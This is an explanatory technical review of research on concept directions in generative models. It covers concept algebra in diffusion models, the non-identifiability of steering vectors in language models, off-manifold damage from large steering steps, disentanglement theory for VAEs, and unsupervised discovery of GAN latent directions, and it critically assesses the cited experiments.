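$$s[x](y) = \nabla_y \log p(y \mid x)$$

Here y is the image. The score has one entry for every number in the image, and each entry is the rate at which the log-probability of the image, given the prompt, would change if that number increased. A diffusion model's noise prediction equals the score multiplied by a factor that depends on the denoising step, so anyone who can run the model can compute the score.

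The derivation depends on a condition called causal separability. Take style as z and content as w. They are causally separable if one could produce the part of the image that depends on style without knowing the content, produce the part that depends on content without knowing the style, and then combine the two. The probability of an image is then a product with one factor for style and one for content. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the score is also a sum:

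$$s[z, w](y) = s_Z[z](y) + s_W[w](y) + s_0(y)$$

When two prompts differ only in style, such as "a mathematician in Art Deco style" and "a mathematician in Impressionist style", subtracting one score from the other cancels the last two terms and leaves a vector that depends only on style. Such differences span the style subspace. The subspace for a concept with L possible values has at most L − 1 dimensions, so one dimension is enough for a concept with two values.

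To edit an image, Wang and colleagues replace the part of the score that lies in this subspace:

$$s_{\text{edit}} = (I - P)\, s[x_{\text{orig}}] + P\, s[x_{\text{new}}]$$

P is the projection onto the subspace, and I − P keeps everything else. If a score had only two numbers and the first represented style, an original score of (3, 4) and a new one of (−2, 1) would combine into (−2, 4), which has the new style and the old content. The program recomputes P at every denoising step because the subspace depends on the current noisy image. So even when all its assumptions hold, the theory doesn't imply that each concept has one fixed vector.

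Concept algebra worked well on the kind of image it was designed for. Wang and colleagues tried 49 combinations of content and style that rarely occur in training data, such as a nuclear power plant in Baroque style, and asked ten people which method best produced both. The raters chose concept algebra 47.6% of the time, plain prompting 16.2%, and a method that adds the style's score without projecting it 16.4%. The rest of the time, they rejected all three images.

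The theory also predicts a failure that is at least as informative. The visible signs of sex differ between species, since male deer have antlers and men don't, so sex and species aren't causally separable. A sex direction that Wang and colleagues computed from the prompts "a buck on the grass" and "a doe on the grass" failed to change the sex of a nurse in generated images.

Concept algebra also gives a meaning to some points in a concept's subspace that match no prompt, and these points can produce coherent images. Wang and colleagues averaged the scores for "a male nurse" and "a female nurse", projected the result onto the sex subspace, and got androgynous figures. This is the closest the theory comes to an unnamed concept, but it isn't very close, because the subspace came from the prompts "a man" and "a woman" and the word "androgynous" already describes the result. By definition, C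 also contains only what matters to caption writers, so the theory doesn't cover a visual pattern that recurs in images but never influences a caption.

### What happened with food

Causal separability is easy to violate, and food provides many examples. Zeng, Chen and Wong (2024), in *Understanding the Limitations of Diffusion Concept Algebra Through Food*, built a subspace for regional cuisines and checked whether prompts with the same cuisine formed clusters in it. They used the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when clusters are tight and well separated. If the subspace encoded only cuisine, correcting for the ingredient would not change the score.

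| Prompts | Silhouette score | After correcting for ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| "[ingredient] in [region] cuisine" | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| "food in [region] cuisine made with [ingredient]" | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Changing bread to Japanese cuisine, with foods tied to a region, such as sushi and tacos | −0.17 | 0.54 |
| Cooking techniques instead of cuisines (raw chicken) | 0.11 | 0.11 |

In the first row, the ingredient strongly affected a subspace that was supposed to exclude it. Rewording the prompts removed most of the problem, so the direction a researcher finds depends partly on phrasing. The low score for cooking techniques, however, didn't change after the correction, which suggests that the subspace contained little information about cooking to begin with.

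The images had errors that a viewer might miss at a glance. Changing bread to Japanese cuisine produced sushi with a bread-like top, and changing chicken to fast food produced a burger shaped like a chicken. When Zeng and colleagues asked for boiled or poached food, the food often stayed the same while other parts of the picture changed. Edits toward Asian cuisine often added chopsticks and small dishes of rice.

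An edit that adds chopsticks to picture after picture would pass a consistency test. It shows that the model associates chopsticks with the cuisine, which is a real pattern in the data but not the concept the researchers thought they were editing. One possible cause is that Zeng and colleagues represented each region with a single prompt, so its most typical dish may have stood in for the whole cuisine.

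### Many vectors, one effect

Concept algebra derives a direction from prompts that differ in a known way. Steering researchers often start with a vector and infer the concept from its effect. If the vector makes text more formal, they conclude that it represents formality. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that this inference fails because infinitely many other vectors would have had the same effect.

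Their argument uses logits, the numbers from which a language model computes the probability of each possible next token. For a small step, the change in the logits is approximately αJv. J is the Jacobian, a matrix that records how fast each logit changes with each number in the internal state. If some vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, then

$$J(v + v_0) = Jv + Jv_0 = Jv$$

so v and v + v₀ have the same first-order effect. The set of all such v₀ is called the null space of J.

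A model with three internal numbers and two logits is enough to show this:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad v = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad v_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Steering with v changes the logits by (2, 0), and steering with v₀ leaves them unchanged. Steering with v + v₀ = (3, 1, −1) therefore has the same effect as steering with v. So does steering with v − 4v₀ = (−2, −4, 4), even though this vector points partly away from v. The cosine similarity between v − 4v₀ and v is −0.33, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way, 0 that they are perpendicular and −1 that they are opposite.

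The algebra is correct, but it applies only if J has a null space, and in a real model J may not have an exact one. The vocabulary has more tokens than the state has dimensions, so J has more rows than columns and could have no null space. Each prompt also has its own J, and v₀ would have to lie in the null space of every one.

Venkatesh and Kurapath support their assumption by measuring how the states of two models vary across 200 prompts. They found significant variation in only about 60 of 4,096 dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B, and in 116 to 139 of 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B. These measurements are weak support. If each prompt supplies one state, 200 prompts can't vary in more than 199 dimensions, so the method would find an apparent null space of at least 90% in any model this wide. More importantly, a dimension in which ordinary states don't vary may still affect the model's output. Pushing a state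 in that direction makes it unlike ordinary states, and the effect could be large. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they haven't verified that the dimensions without variation are the same ones that don't affect the output.

A weaker version of the argument avoids these problems. Experimenters often judge steering by one number, such as an average formality score. The Jacobian of that score with respect to 4,096 internal numbers has a single row, so its null space has at least 4,095 dimensions. For small steps, then, a single score can't determine which direction produced it. Measuring more aspects of the output reduces the ambiguity, as do extra assumptions about the direction. Unsupervised learning similarly needs extra assumptions to recover the true factors behind data.

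### Do the experiments confirm it?

Venkatesh and Kurapath also tested the claim on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, using five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait they wrote 50 pairs of contrasting prompts and took the average difference between the internal states as v. They then steered the models with v and with v + v⊥, where v⊥ was a random vector perpendicular to v, and had classifiers score the resulting texts for the trait.

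They compared the scores using Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, a value below 0.2 is negligible. Averaged over ten random vectors per trait, d was 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen, so adding v⊥ made almost no difference to the traits.

However, v⊥ had a length of 1, while v was a raw difference of unreported length. If v had a length of 10, v + v⊥ would have a length of 10.05 and point less than 6 degrees away from v, so the experiment would have compared v with a near copy of itself. Small pushes may also have little effect in any direction. Gupta and colleagues found that states near real weekdays are insensitive to small perturbations, and in Llama this held for pushes along the circle, outward from it and out of its plane. A weak response to a vector of length 1 therefore doesn't show that the vector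 lies in a null space.

The paper's own logit measurements support this objection. Adding a v⊥ as long as v moved the logits 85 to 105% as far as adding v did in Qwen, and 54 to 84% as far in Llama. If the v⊥ vectors had been in the null space, adding them would barely have moved the logits.

Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that adding v⊥ to v changed the logits only 0.47 to 0.73 times as much as replacing v with a random vector of the same length. But geometry alone predicts a ratio of about 0.71, because adding v⊥ moves the state by one length of v, whereas replacing v with a random vector, which is nearly perpendicular to it, moves the state by about √2 lengths. Qwen's ratios, from 0.67 to 0.73, are what one would expect if the model were equally sensitive to every direction. Llama's were lower, from 0.47 to 0.68, so there may be a real effect in that model, though it is far short of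 equivalence.

In another experiment, they made a second vector for each trait from the same prompts by taking the direction in which the states varied most. Its cosine similarity with v ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, yet Cohen's d between the texts steered with each vector never exceeded 0.27. The vectors in the most extreme pair, for sentiment in Llama, are about 123 degrees apart, which is closer to perpendicular than to opposite, although they describe the pair as pointing in nearly opposite directions.

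The matrix example shows that such vectors can share a strong effect, but it may also be that neither vector steered much. Two ineffective vectors would leave the text equally unchanged and give a d near zero. This second explanation is more plausible because the direction of greatest variation has no natural sign. The calculation can return either a vector or its reverse, and for small steps these have opposite effects. Unless someone had first matched the signs by their effects, vectors that steered strongly should have pushed the trait in opposite directions in about half of the ten pairs, but all ten pairs agreed.

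Comparing steered with unsteered text would settle the matter. Venkatesh and Kurapath state that their vectors reliably shift behaviour in the intended direction, but they don't report trait scores for both kinds of text in any of their tables. One of their results also conflicts with the claim of equivalence. When they repeated the comparison of v and v + v⊥ across different kinds of prompts, Cohen's d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. They attribute this to noisier classifier scores for those traits, but d is the difference in means divided by the spread of the scores, so noisier scores would normally make it smaller.

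The experiments therefore don't show that steering vectors have many equivalents in real models. The more modest argument doesn't depend on the experiments, and it is enough to show that "this vector made the text more formal" doesn't imply "this vector is the model's formality direction".

### Why large steps do damage

The null-space argument concerns small steps. With large ones, the state may leave the data manifold.

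A GAN is the simplest example, because its inputs have a known distribution. Suppose that the input z consists of 512 independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The squares average 1, so the squared length of z is about 512 and its length is about 22.6. The standard deviation of the length is only about 0.7, so nearly all the inputs that the generator receives in training lie in a thin shell around the origin. The probability density is highest at the origin, but almost no samples fall near it.

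Now add a perpendicular step of length 20. By Pythagoras, the new length is

$$\sqrt{512 + 20^2} = \sqrt{912} \approx 30.2$$

This is more than ten standard deviations above the usual length, so the generator has effectively never had an input like it. A step of length 6 would give 23.4, only about one standard deviation above the usual length. Assuming that the step is perpendicular to z introduces little error, because in 512 dimensions any direction chosen independently of z is almost perpendicular to it.

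The calculation doesn't depend on what the direction means. A direction for "older" and a random direction move the input equally far out of the shell, so a random-direction control is useful for detecting damage. Scaling the new input back to a length of 22.6 would restore the usual length but leave the input about 41 degrees from where it started. This rescaling is a simple example of methods that pull states back to the data manifold.

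The same problem arises in language models, because training constrains a network only on the internal states that actually occur. Those states don't fill a neat shell, and nobody has an exact description of the region they occupy. Mackey and colleagues prove that two smooth functions can agree everywhere on the data manifold and still respond very differently to a step off it. They add that training probably keeps a real network's behaviour off the manifold from being arbitrary. Still, an output produced there may reflect how the network happens to extrapolate rather than what it learned from data.

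### Validity decay

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, turn this idea into a model of how steering fails. They assume that the later layers decode a state less reliably the farther it is from the data manifold. Average reliability, which they call validity, is a number D between 0 and 1. For steps in the positive direction they give it the form

$$D(\alpha) = \left(1 + \frac{(\alpha - \alpha_0)^2}{L}\right)^{-p}$$

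where α₀ is the strength at which the steered state lies on the manifold, L sets how far it can move before validity drops, and p sets how steeply validity then falls. Negative steps have their own three constants. Since α₀ needn't be zero, the model allows a fairly large step to land on another part of the manifold, where the output would be sound.

Xu and colleagues measure two things for each question, using one fixed answer that expresses the target concept and one that expresses its opposite. Preference is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers. Utility is the log-odds that the model gives either of them, and represents its general competence. The predicted curves are

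$$\text{preference} = (k\alpha + \beta)\,D(\alpha) + b, \qquad \text{utility} = \beta' D(\alpha) + b'$$

where k measures how well the steering vector lines up with the concept, and the other letters are constants. Preference rises with α as long as validity is high, then levels off or collapses. Utility depends on α only through validity.

Xu and colleagues fitted these curves to Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, using questions about psychopathy, power-seeking and ten other concepts. The fits were close, with R² (1 for a perfect fit) above 0.95 in most settings and never below 0.83. But each preference curve can have nine adjustable constants, and many formulas with that many constants would fit a smooth curve. They also did not measure the distance to the manifold. Another weakness is that their measure of utility falls whenever the model moves away from the two fixed answers, even if it moves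 to a good third answer. The results are consistent with the explanation that steering damages output by pushing states off the manifold, but they do not rule out others.

The model shows why a concept score can mislead. With k = 1, L = 100, p = 1 and the other constants in the preference curve at zero, validity is 0.96 and preference is 1.92 at α = 2. Preference peaks at 5 when α = 10, where validity is 0.5. By α = 50, validity has fallen to 0.04 and preference is 1.92 again. An experimenter who recorded only preference could not distinguish a weak push that left the generative model working from a strong one that almost destroyed its ability to answer.

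Recording utility as well would separate these two cases, but it wouldn't identify the direction, since v + v₀ could give the same pair of numbers as v. A change in output alone therefore shows that a perturbation had an effect, but not which direction inside the model was responsible or whether the effect was a concept or damage.

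## Experiments in which the true factors are known

Nobody has a complete list of the concepts in ordinary photographs or text, so researchers cannot check a direction they find in a large model against one. Synthetic data make this check possible. An experimenter writes a program that draws a shape of a given size, colour and position, trains a model on the pictures alone, and tests whether each latent direction changes one of these settings or several. Researchers call the settings factors, and they call a representation disentangled if each factor has its own coordinate, so that making the shape larger changes only one number in the vector.

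Much of this research uses variational autoencoders (VAEs). A VAE has an encoder, which compresses each image into a short vector, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from that vector and can generate new images from random vectors. Training pushes the coordinates of the vectors to be statistically independent, and engineers hoped that independent coordinates would correspond to the factors.

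### A rotation that the data cannot reveal

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that unlabelled data can't guarantee that a model's latent directions match the true factors. If two or more independent factors generate the data, infinitely many other sets of coordinates have exactly the same distribution as the factors, even though each of these coordinates depends on every factor.

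Two factors are enough to see why. Let z₁ be the size of a shape and z₂ its blueness, and let both be independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Rotating these axes by 45 degrees gives two new coordinates:

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_2 - z_1}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The variables u₁ and u₂ each have variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Because they are jointly normal, zero covariance makes them independent, so (u₁, u₂) has the same distribution as (z₁, z₂). A generator that takes u as its input can recover the factors as z₁ = (u₁ − u₂)/√2 and z₂ = (u₁ + u₂)/√2, and then draw the same pictures with the same frequencies as a generator that takes z. The pictures therefore cannot show which generator has the right coordinates, however many there are. In the generator that takes u, raising u₁ by 1 makes the shape larger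 and bluer, by 0.71 each, and raising u₂ by 1 makes it smaller and bluer.

The proof extends this to other distributions by converting each factor to a normal variable, rotating, and converting back.

The u₁ direction would do well on the five tests. It makes shapes larger and bluer from any starting point, in proportion to steering strength, without affecting their outline or position. The ordinary pictures that score highest along it show large blue shapes, which anyone can confirm exist. Someone without the list of factors might reasonably report that the direction encodes an unnamed concept. But size and colour are unrelated in these data, so large blue shapes are no more common than large red ones, and the model has not learned a link between the two factors. The tests can distinguish a concept from damage or a fallback output, but not one factor from a consistent mixture of several.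 This problem differs from the null-space ambiguity because everyone can agree on what the direction does.

### Twelve thousand models

The theorem does not rule out that some training methods happen to favour the true factors. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained six kinds of VAE, each with its own penalty for entangled coordinates. They used six penalty strengths, seven data sets and 50 random seeds, which fix the chance elements of training such as the network's starting values. This gave 12,600 models. The data sets included simple flat shapes, cars, and a version of the flat shapes on patches of Munch's *The Scream*. Every model used the same network design and a latent vector of ten numbers.

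They scored the models with six measures of disentanglement, all of which require the true factors:

| Measure | What it computes |
|---|---|
| BetaVAE score | How often a linear classifier can tell which factor the experimenter held fixed in a batch of images |
| FactorVAE score | The same, but using only which coordinate varied least in the batch |
| Mutual information gap (MIG) | How much more the best coordinate reveals about a factor than the second best does |
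| SAP score | A similar gap, based on how well single coordinates predict the factor |
| Modularity | Whether each coordinate carries information about at most one factor |
| DCI disentanglement | Whether each coordinate matters for predicting only one factor |

The mutual information gap shows how such a measure catches the rotation. For K factors it is

$$\text{MIG} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{I(v_{j_k}; z_k) - \max_{j \neq j_k} I(v_j; z_k)}{H(z_k)}$$

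where I(v_j; z_k) is the information that coordinate v_j carries about factor z_k, j_k is the most informative coordinate, and H(z_k) is the factor's total uncertainty. (The calculation sorts continuous values into bins.) If each coordinate equals one factor, the MIG is 1. After the 45-degree rotation, u₁ and u₂ are equally informative about size and equally informative about colour, so the MIG is 0.

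On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41%. A run with a poor setting and a favorable seed often scored higher than one with a good setting and an unfavorable seed.

Locatello and colleagues also could not identify the good models without labels. Quantities that need no labels, such as how accurately a model rebuilt its images, had no consistent relationship with disentanglement. They also chose the setting that scored best with one seed and compared it with a randomly chosen model on a new seed. The chosen setting did at least as well 80.7% of the time when the data set and measure stayed the same. This fell to 59.3% on a different data set and to 54.9%, little better than chance, when both the data set and the measure changed.

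The effect of the random seed is the most worrying of these results for anyone studying a large model. Two runs with the same data, network and objective can divide up the same factors differently, so a direction in one trained model may partly reflect the model's random starting values. Retraining the model from several seeds would test this, but would be extremely expensive for the largest models.

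Later work broadly supports the finding about seeds, though the size of the effect depends on the method and data. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) found DCI scores from 0.157 to 0.471 when one method, β-VAE, was trained on two-dimensional shapes with different seeds. Scores for another method, FactorVAE, varied little on three-dimensional shapes, with a standard deviation of 0.031.

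The measures don't always agree, so which model is better disentangled can depend on the measure, even when the true factors are known. Locatello and colleagues found that all the measures except Modularity tended to rise together, but how closely depended on the data. The longer version of their study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that the measures differ systematically. On the car images in *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025), the method DisDiff-VQ beat the paper's new method on the FactorVAE score, 0.976 to 0.877, but lost on DCI, 0.232 to 0.365.

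### Assumptions that restore uniqueness

The theorem implies that methods need extra information or assumptions. Some researchers add labels or other side information about each example. Others use pairs of images known to share a factor, or the order of frames in a video. Still others restrict the kinds of function that can turn factors into images.

Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, need no labels. Their main assumption is that different factors change the image in perpendicular directions. If f turns factors into an image, then

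$$\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_i}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_j} = 0 \qquad \text{for } i \neq j$$

at every point. With some technical conditions on f, they prove that this identifies the factors in either of two cases. One is that the factors are independent and at most one of them is normally distributed. The other is that the factors have bounded ranges and every combination of their values can occur, even if some combinations are rare. "Identifies" here allows for reordering the factors and relabelling the scale of each.

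The rotation shows why the first case needs its condition on normal distributions. If size and colour are both normal and affect the image equally strongly, u₁ and u₂ also have perpendicular effects, so the ambiguity remains.

Simon and colleagues explain the second case with a ball on a rectangular field. We can describe its position by x and y coordinates or by its distance and angle from the centre, and both descriptions satisfy the perpendicularity condition. But every x can occur with every y, whereas the greatest distances occur only at angles that point to the corners. Therefore, only the description by x and y meets the requirement that all combinations be possible.

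They tested the theory on 720 models trained on artificial data that satisfied its assumptions. Models without the perpendicularity constraint fitted the data well but consistently failed to recover the factors, while constrained models often recovered them almost perfectly. Ordinary VAEs have a built-in tendency toward perpendicular effects, which may explain why they sometimes succeed. When Simon and colleagues removed this tendency from a β-VAE, its average DCI score on three-dimensional shapes fell from 0.53 to 0.18. Even the unmodified β-VAE was unreliable, with a standard deviation of 0.30 across ten seeds.

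Simon and colleagues' result is consistent with the theorem, which shows only that unsupervised disentanglement requires some assumption. They present it as a challenge to the view that such disentanglement is impossible. Their assumption that separate concepts have perpendicular effects on the image can fail on real photographs. Ageing turns hair grey, for example, so age and hair colour change some of the same pixels in the same way. Simon and colleagues treat perpendicular effects as part of what makes something a separate concept, but a researcher studying age and hair colour may not accept that definition.

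### Concepts that appear before prompts can reach them

A model may also hold a concept that its ordinary input doesn't bring out. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) studied how this happens during training. They describe a model's progress in a concept space, where each axis is one factor of the data, such as colour or size. The average colour and size of the circles that a model draws for a given request mark a point in this space, and the point moves as training proceeds.

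Park and colleagues' main experiment used pictures of circles, 32 pixels square, at random positions. The circles were red or blue and large or small, with 2,048 pictures of each kind. They trained a diffusion model on large red, large blue and small red circles, and held back the small blue ones. The model received the requested colour and size as numbers rather than words. To draw a small blue circle, it had to combine a size and a colour that had never appeared together in its training pictures. Separate classifiers, which made no errors on test images, labelled its output by colour and size.

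How fast the model learned a factor depended on the factor's concept signal, defined as

$$\sigma_i = \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{G}(z)}{\partial z_i}\right|$$

where 𝒢 is the program that draws the pictures. This is the amount by which a picture changes when factor i changes slightly. A vivid red and a vivid blue give colour a strong signal, while two similar purples give it a weak one. The stronger the signal for a factor, the fewer training steps the model needed before it got that factor right in small blue circles.

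Early in training, when prompted for a small blue circle, the model drew the closest combination from its training data. It drew small red circles when size had the stronger signal and large blue ones when colour did. Its path through concept space then turned sharply toward small blue.

Park and colleagues suspected that the model could already vary colour and size separately at the turn, even though it still drew the wrong circle. They compared three ways of asking for one, in five training runs:

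- A plain prompt gave the requested colour and size. It began to work after about 8,000 training steps, and only in some runs.
- "Overprompting" asked for a more extreme blue than the one wanted. It worked in every run from about 6,000 steps.
- A latent intervention changed the vector h that the network computed from the request. It also worked in every run from about 6,000 steps.

The latent intervention was

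$$h' = h + \alpha h_{\text{blue}} - \beta h_{\text{large}}$$

To get h_blue, they ran a request for something very blue through the same part of the network and projected h onto the result. They found h_large similarly, from a request for a large circle. The intervention strengthened the existing blue component of h and weakened the "large" component, without using any picture of a small blue circle.

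The alternative methods had more chances to succeed than the plain prompt did. Park and colleagues tried four values each of α and β, and for overprompting they reported the best of five colours. But the same searches failed before about 6,000 training steps, so extra attempts alone can't explain the result. Increasing the guidance weight, which makes a diffusion model follow its prompt more closely, also worked only after the turn. The agreement between the two successful methods is limited evidence, because both rely on the network's response to an extreme blue.

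A less dramatic possibility is that the model was responding to blue in small circles, but too weakly for the picture to look blue, and a harder push made up the difference. That would still mean that the network had the necessary direction and that plain prompts did not move the state far enough along it. In some runs, Park and colleagues could also get an early version of the model to draw small blue circles by giving it the fully trained version of the component that reads the request. The rest of the network in those runs could already draw them, and training still had to connect the request to that ability.

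Something similar happened with photographs of celebrities. A model trained without pictures of women in hats still failed to draw them from a plain prompt after 2 million training steps, but latent interventions produced them from about step 500,000 onward.

Incomplete descriptions of the training data can make a direction mix factors. In another experiment, Park and colleagues trained a model on red triangles, red circles and blue circles, and removed the colour from some of the descriptions of red triangles. As they removed more, requests for a blue triangle produced purple triangles and eventually red ones, because the model had learned that "triangle" meant "red triangle". When half the descriptions lacked the colour, plain prompts failed in three of five runs even after 2,000 steps, while overprompting reached 100% accuracy after about 1,000.

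A failed prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a concept. However, small blue circles and women in hats are new combinations of familiar concepts, so these experiments don't show that a model can contain a concept that nobody has described.

### What steering can reach, and what it cannot

Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh came closer to testing for undescribed concepts in *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models* (2025). Their pictures showed one coloured shape partly covering another, in 54 combinations, with captions such as "a red triangle behind a green square". They damaged the data in controlled ways, trained diffusion models on it, and compared prompting with steering.

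Steering often succeeded where prompting failed. When no training picture had a square in front, prompts could not produce one, but adding a vector to the prompt's embedding produced the full target picture more than half the time. When every blue shape at the back of the training pictures was a circle and every circle at the back was blue, steering could partly separate the color from the shape, but prompting could not. Both methods worked much less well when a concept appeared in fewer than about 1% of the training pictures.

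These results are weaker evidence of a hidden concept than Park and colleagues' results. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues optimised each steering vector on pictures of the combination they wanted. The vectors added to the prompt had 5,120 numbers for a full caption, so the optimisation may have supplied some information the model lacked.

That makes their negative result more informative. When they left a factor out of every caption, such as the colour of the shape at the back, the models still included it in their images, but neither prompting nor steering could control it well. Accuracy on the missing factor stayed near chance, even though the optimisation used images showing the correct value. They argue that captions help to organise a model's latent space. A visual pattern that no caption mentions might be an unnamed concept, so the result is evidence against finding such concepts by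 adding a fixed vector to a text-conditioned model. The model may still represent the pattern, since they steered only the prompt embedding and the narrow middle layer. The starting noise may determine the missing colour, for instance.

Language models can also learn to express a concept when prompted before steering can produce it. In *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, She, Li and colleagues (2025) tested saved versions of CrystalCoder from different points in training. Steering toward anger had no clear effect until about 68% of the way through training, well after the model could express anger when prompted. Steering also worked fairly early for fear, but it worked later and more weakly for sadness, surprise and disgust.

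Park and colleagues found the opposite order, but the two experiments tested different things. Angry sentences are common in ordinary text, whereas Park and colleagues had withheld small blue circles. She and colleagues suggest that a model may represent an emotion before its states separate cleanly along one direction, as steering requires. If so, a failed steering attempt doesn't prove that a concept is missing, any more than a failed prompt does.

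### From circles to large models

The rotation applies to large models as well as small ones, because one counterexample is enough to show that consistent effects don't guarantee a single factor. The figures of 6,000 steps and 1% don't generalize in this way, because they depend on small networks and on pictures with a few independent factors. Park and colleagues acknowledge that real concepts are often hierarchical or describe relations between things.

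Some evidence suggests that the explanations generalise, even if the numbers don't. In *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization*, Yang, Park and colleagues (2024) reduced the problem to copying points drawn from a few clusters, which is simple enough to solve mathematically. Their networks learned factors with strong signals first, as the diffusion models had. They also used their theory to predict that a model could approach the held-out combination early, turn away toward the training examples, and then return. They confirmed this in a diffusion model. Most of the group had worked on the original experiments, so this isn't an independent replication.

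A mechanism found in small models can also take a different form in a larger one. In *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, Bradley (2025) studied models that draw simple objects at requested places. The models that could draw more objects than they had seen in training predicted each part of the picture from nearby pixels and only the relevant part of the request. Forcing a failing model to work this way made it succeed. In SDXL, a large text-to-image model, Bradley found little sign of this selective use of the prompt in pixel space, but did find it in the network's internal features.

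Not knowing the true factors is a harder problem to overcome. *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) reports evidence that pretrained diffusion models already encode combinations absent from their training data, but its tests recombine factors that the researchers know in advance. Such tests can detect unfamiliar combinations of those factors, but not a factor the researchers left out.

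## Searching image models for directions, and whether people agree on what they show

A program that searches the model for directions by itself might find factors that researchers left off their list. It needs a score to maximise, but nobody knows how to compute whether a direction encodes a concept. Search methods therefore maximise something easier to compute, such as how much the image changes, and people then look at the results to decide what each direction means.

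### Directions that a second network can tell apart

Voynov and Babenko (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, rewarded directions for being easy to tell apart. Their program starts with a matrix whose columns a₁, …, a_K are the directions. At each training step it draws a latent code z, picks a column k and a steering strength ε between −6 and 6, and generates two images, G(z) and G(z + εa_k). A second network, the reconstructor, receives the pair and predicts both k and ε. The GAN stays fixed while the program adjusts the directions and the reconstructor together to minimise

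$$L = L_{cl}(k, \hat k) + \lambda\, L_r(\varepsilon, \hat\varepsilon)$$

The first term penalises predicting the wrong direction, the second penalises error in the predicted strength, and λ is a weight, normally 0.25.

On its own, the first term can reward directions that ruin the image. When Voynov and Babenko let the columns have any length, many grew very long, because a long enough step gives nearly the same image from every z, which the reconstructor can easily recognise. They fixed the lengths at 1, but without the second term the search still found "collapse" directions, which turn every starting image into the same image. These directions are consistent and distinctive but don't express a concept. The second term discourages them because the reconstructor can't recover the strength of a step if every strength gives the same image.

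Voynov and Babenko asked eleven people with a background in machine learning to judge whether each direction was interpretable from its effect on ten starting points. A direction counted as interpretable if it consistently changed a single factor that was easy to interpret. On handwritten digits, the reconstructor identified the right direction 88% of the time with or without the second term, but the interpretability rating was 47% with the term and 27% without it. Sets of directions that the reconstructor distinguishes equally well can therefore differ greatly in how much sense they make to people.

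The comparison with random directions supports this:

| Images | Random: told apart | Found: told apart | Random: interpretable | Found: interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 46% | 88% | 6% | 47% |
| Anime faces | 85% | 99% | 0% | 26% |
| Celebrity faces | 60% | 90% | 29% | 30% |
| ImageNet photographs | 76% | 85% | 19% | 69% |

For anime faces, the reconstructor could usually tell random directions apart, but the assessors found none of them interpretable. For celebrity faces, the search made directions much easier to tell apart but hardly more interpretable. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, the search did far better than random directions, but the coordinate axes of z scored 66% without any search.

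A direction that changed every image in the same unfamiliar way would pass the assessors' question about consistency but fail their second question, about ease of interpretation. The test therefore can't distinguish a coherent concept that has no name from an incoherent change.

Voynov and Babenko also devised a check against real images, which comes close to the fifth test. They moved generated images forward or backward along a direction and trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart. They used this classifier to sort real images into two groups, then trained a new classifier on those real images alone and tested it on the generated ones. If the direction follows something that varies in real images, the new classifier should sort the generated images correctly. On celebrity faces, found directions scored 0.66 and random ones 0.56, but both averaged 0.71 on ImageNet. Random directions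 for anime faces scored 0.81, although the assessors had rejected all of them. A consistent mixture of factors, like the one that makes shapes both larger and bluer, could presumably pass this check too.

One of the ImageNet directions has better support. It turns the background white and leaves the main object unchanged. Voynov and Babenko used it to label the object's pixels in generated images, then trained another network on those labels. That network found the main object in real photographs about as accurately as other methods that used the same amount of human labelling. This is good evidence that the direction follows a real distinction between object and background. However, that distinction already has a name, and someone picked the direction by looking through the candidates. The direction also turns pictures of coral reefs, which have no clear foreground, entirely blank.

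Even this direction damages images at high strength. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures the statistical distance between a set of generated images and real ones, rose from 10.2 with no perturbation to 14.9 at a strength of 6 and 27.3 at 12.

### Directions of greatest variation

*GANSpace* (2020) searches for directions of high variance using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. In StyleGAN, it samples many w vectors and runs PCA on them. BigGAN, a GAN that generates many categories of image, has no w, and PCA on z would not single out any direction because every direction in z has the same variance. GANSpace instead runs PCA on the activations of an early layer and uses linear regression to map the components back to z, as *Generative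 Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025) describes.

A single component can combine several concepts. In StyleGAN2, the second component rotates the head but also changes gender expression and identity. Applying it only at the first three layers leaves a fairly pure rotation. In *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023) found that GANSpace produces a wide range of high-quality edits, but many can be highly entangled. They separated the edits better with independent component analysis, which looks for directions that are statistically independent, not merely uncorrelated.

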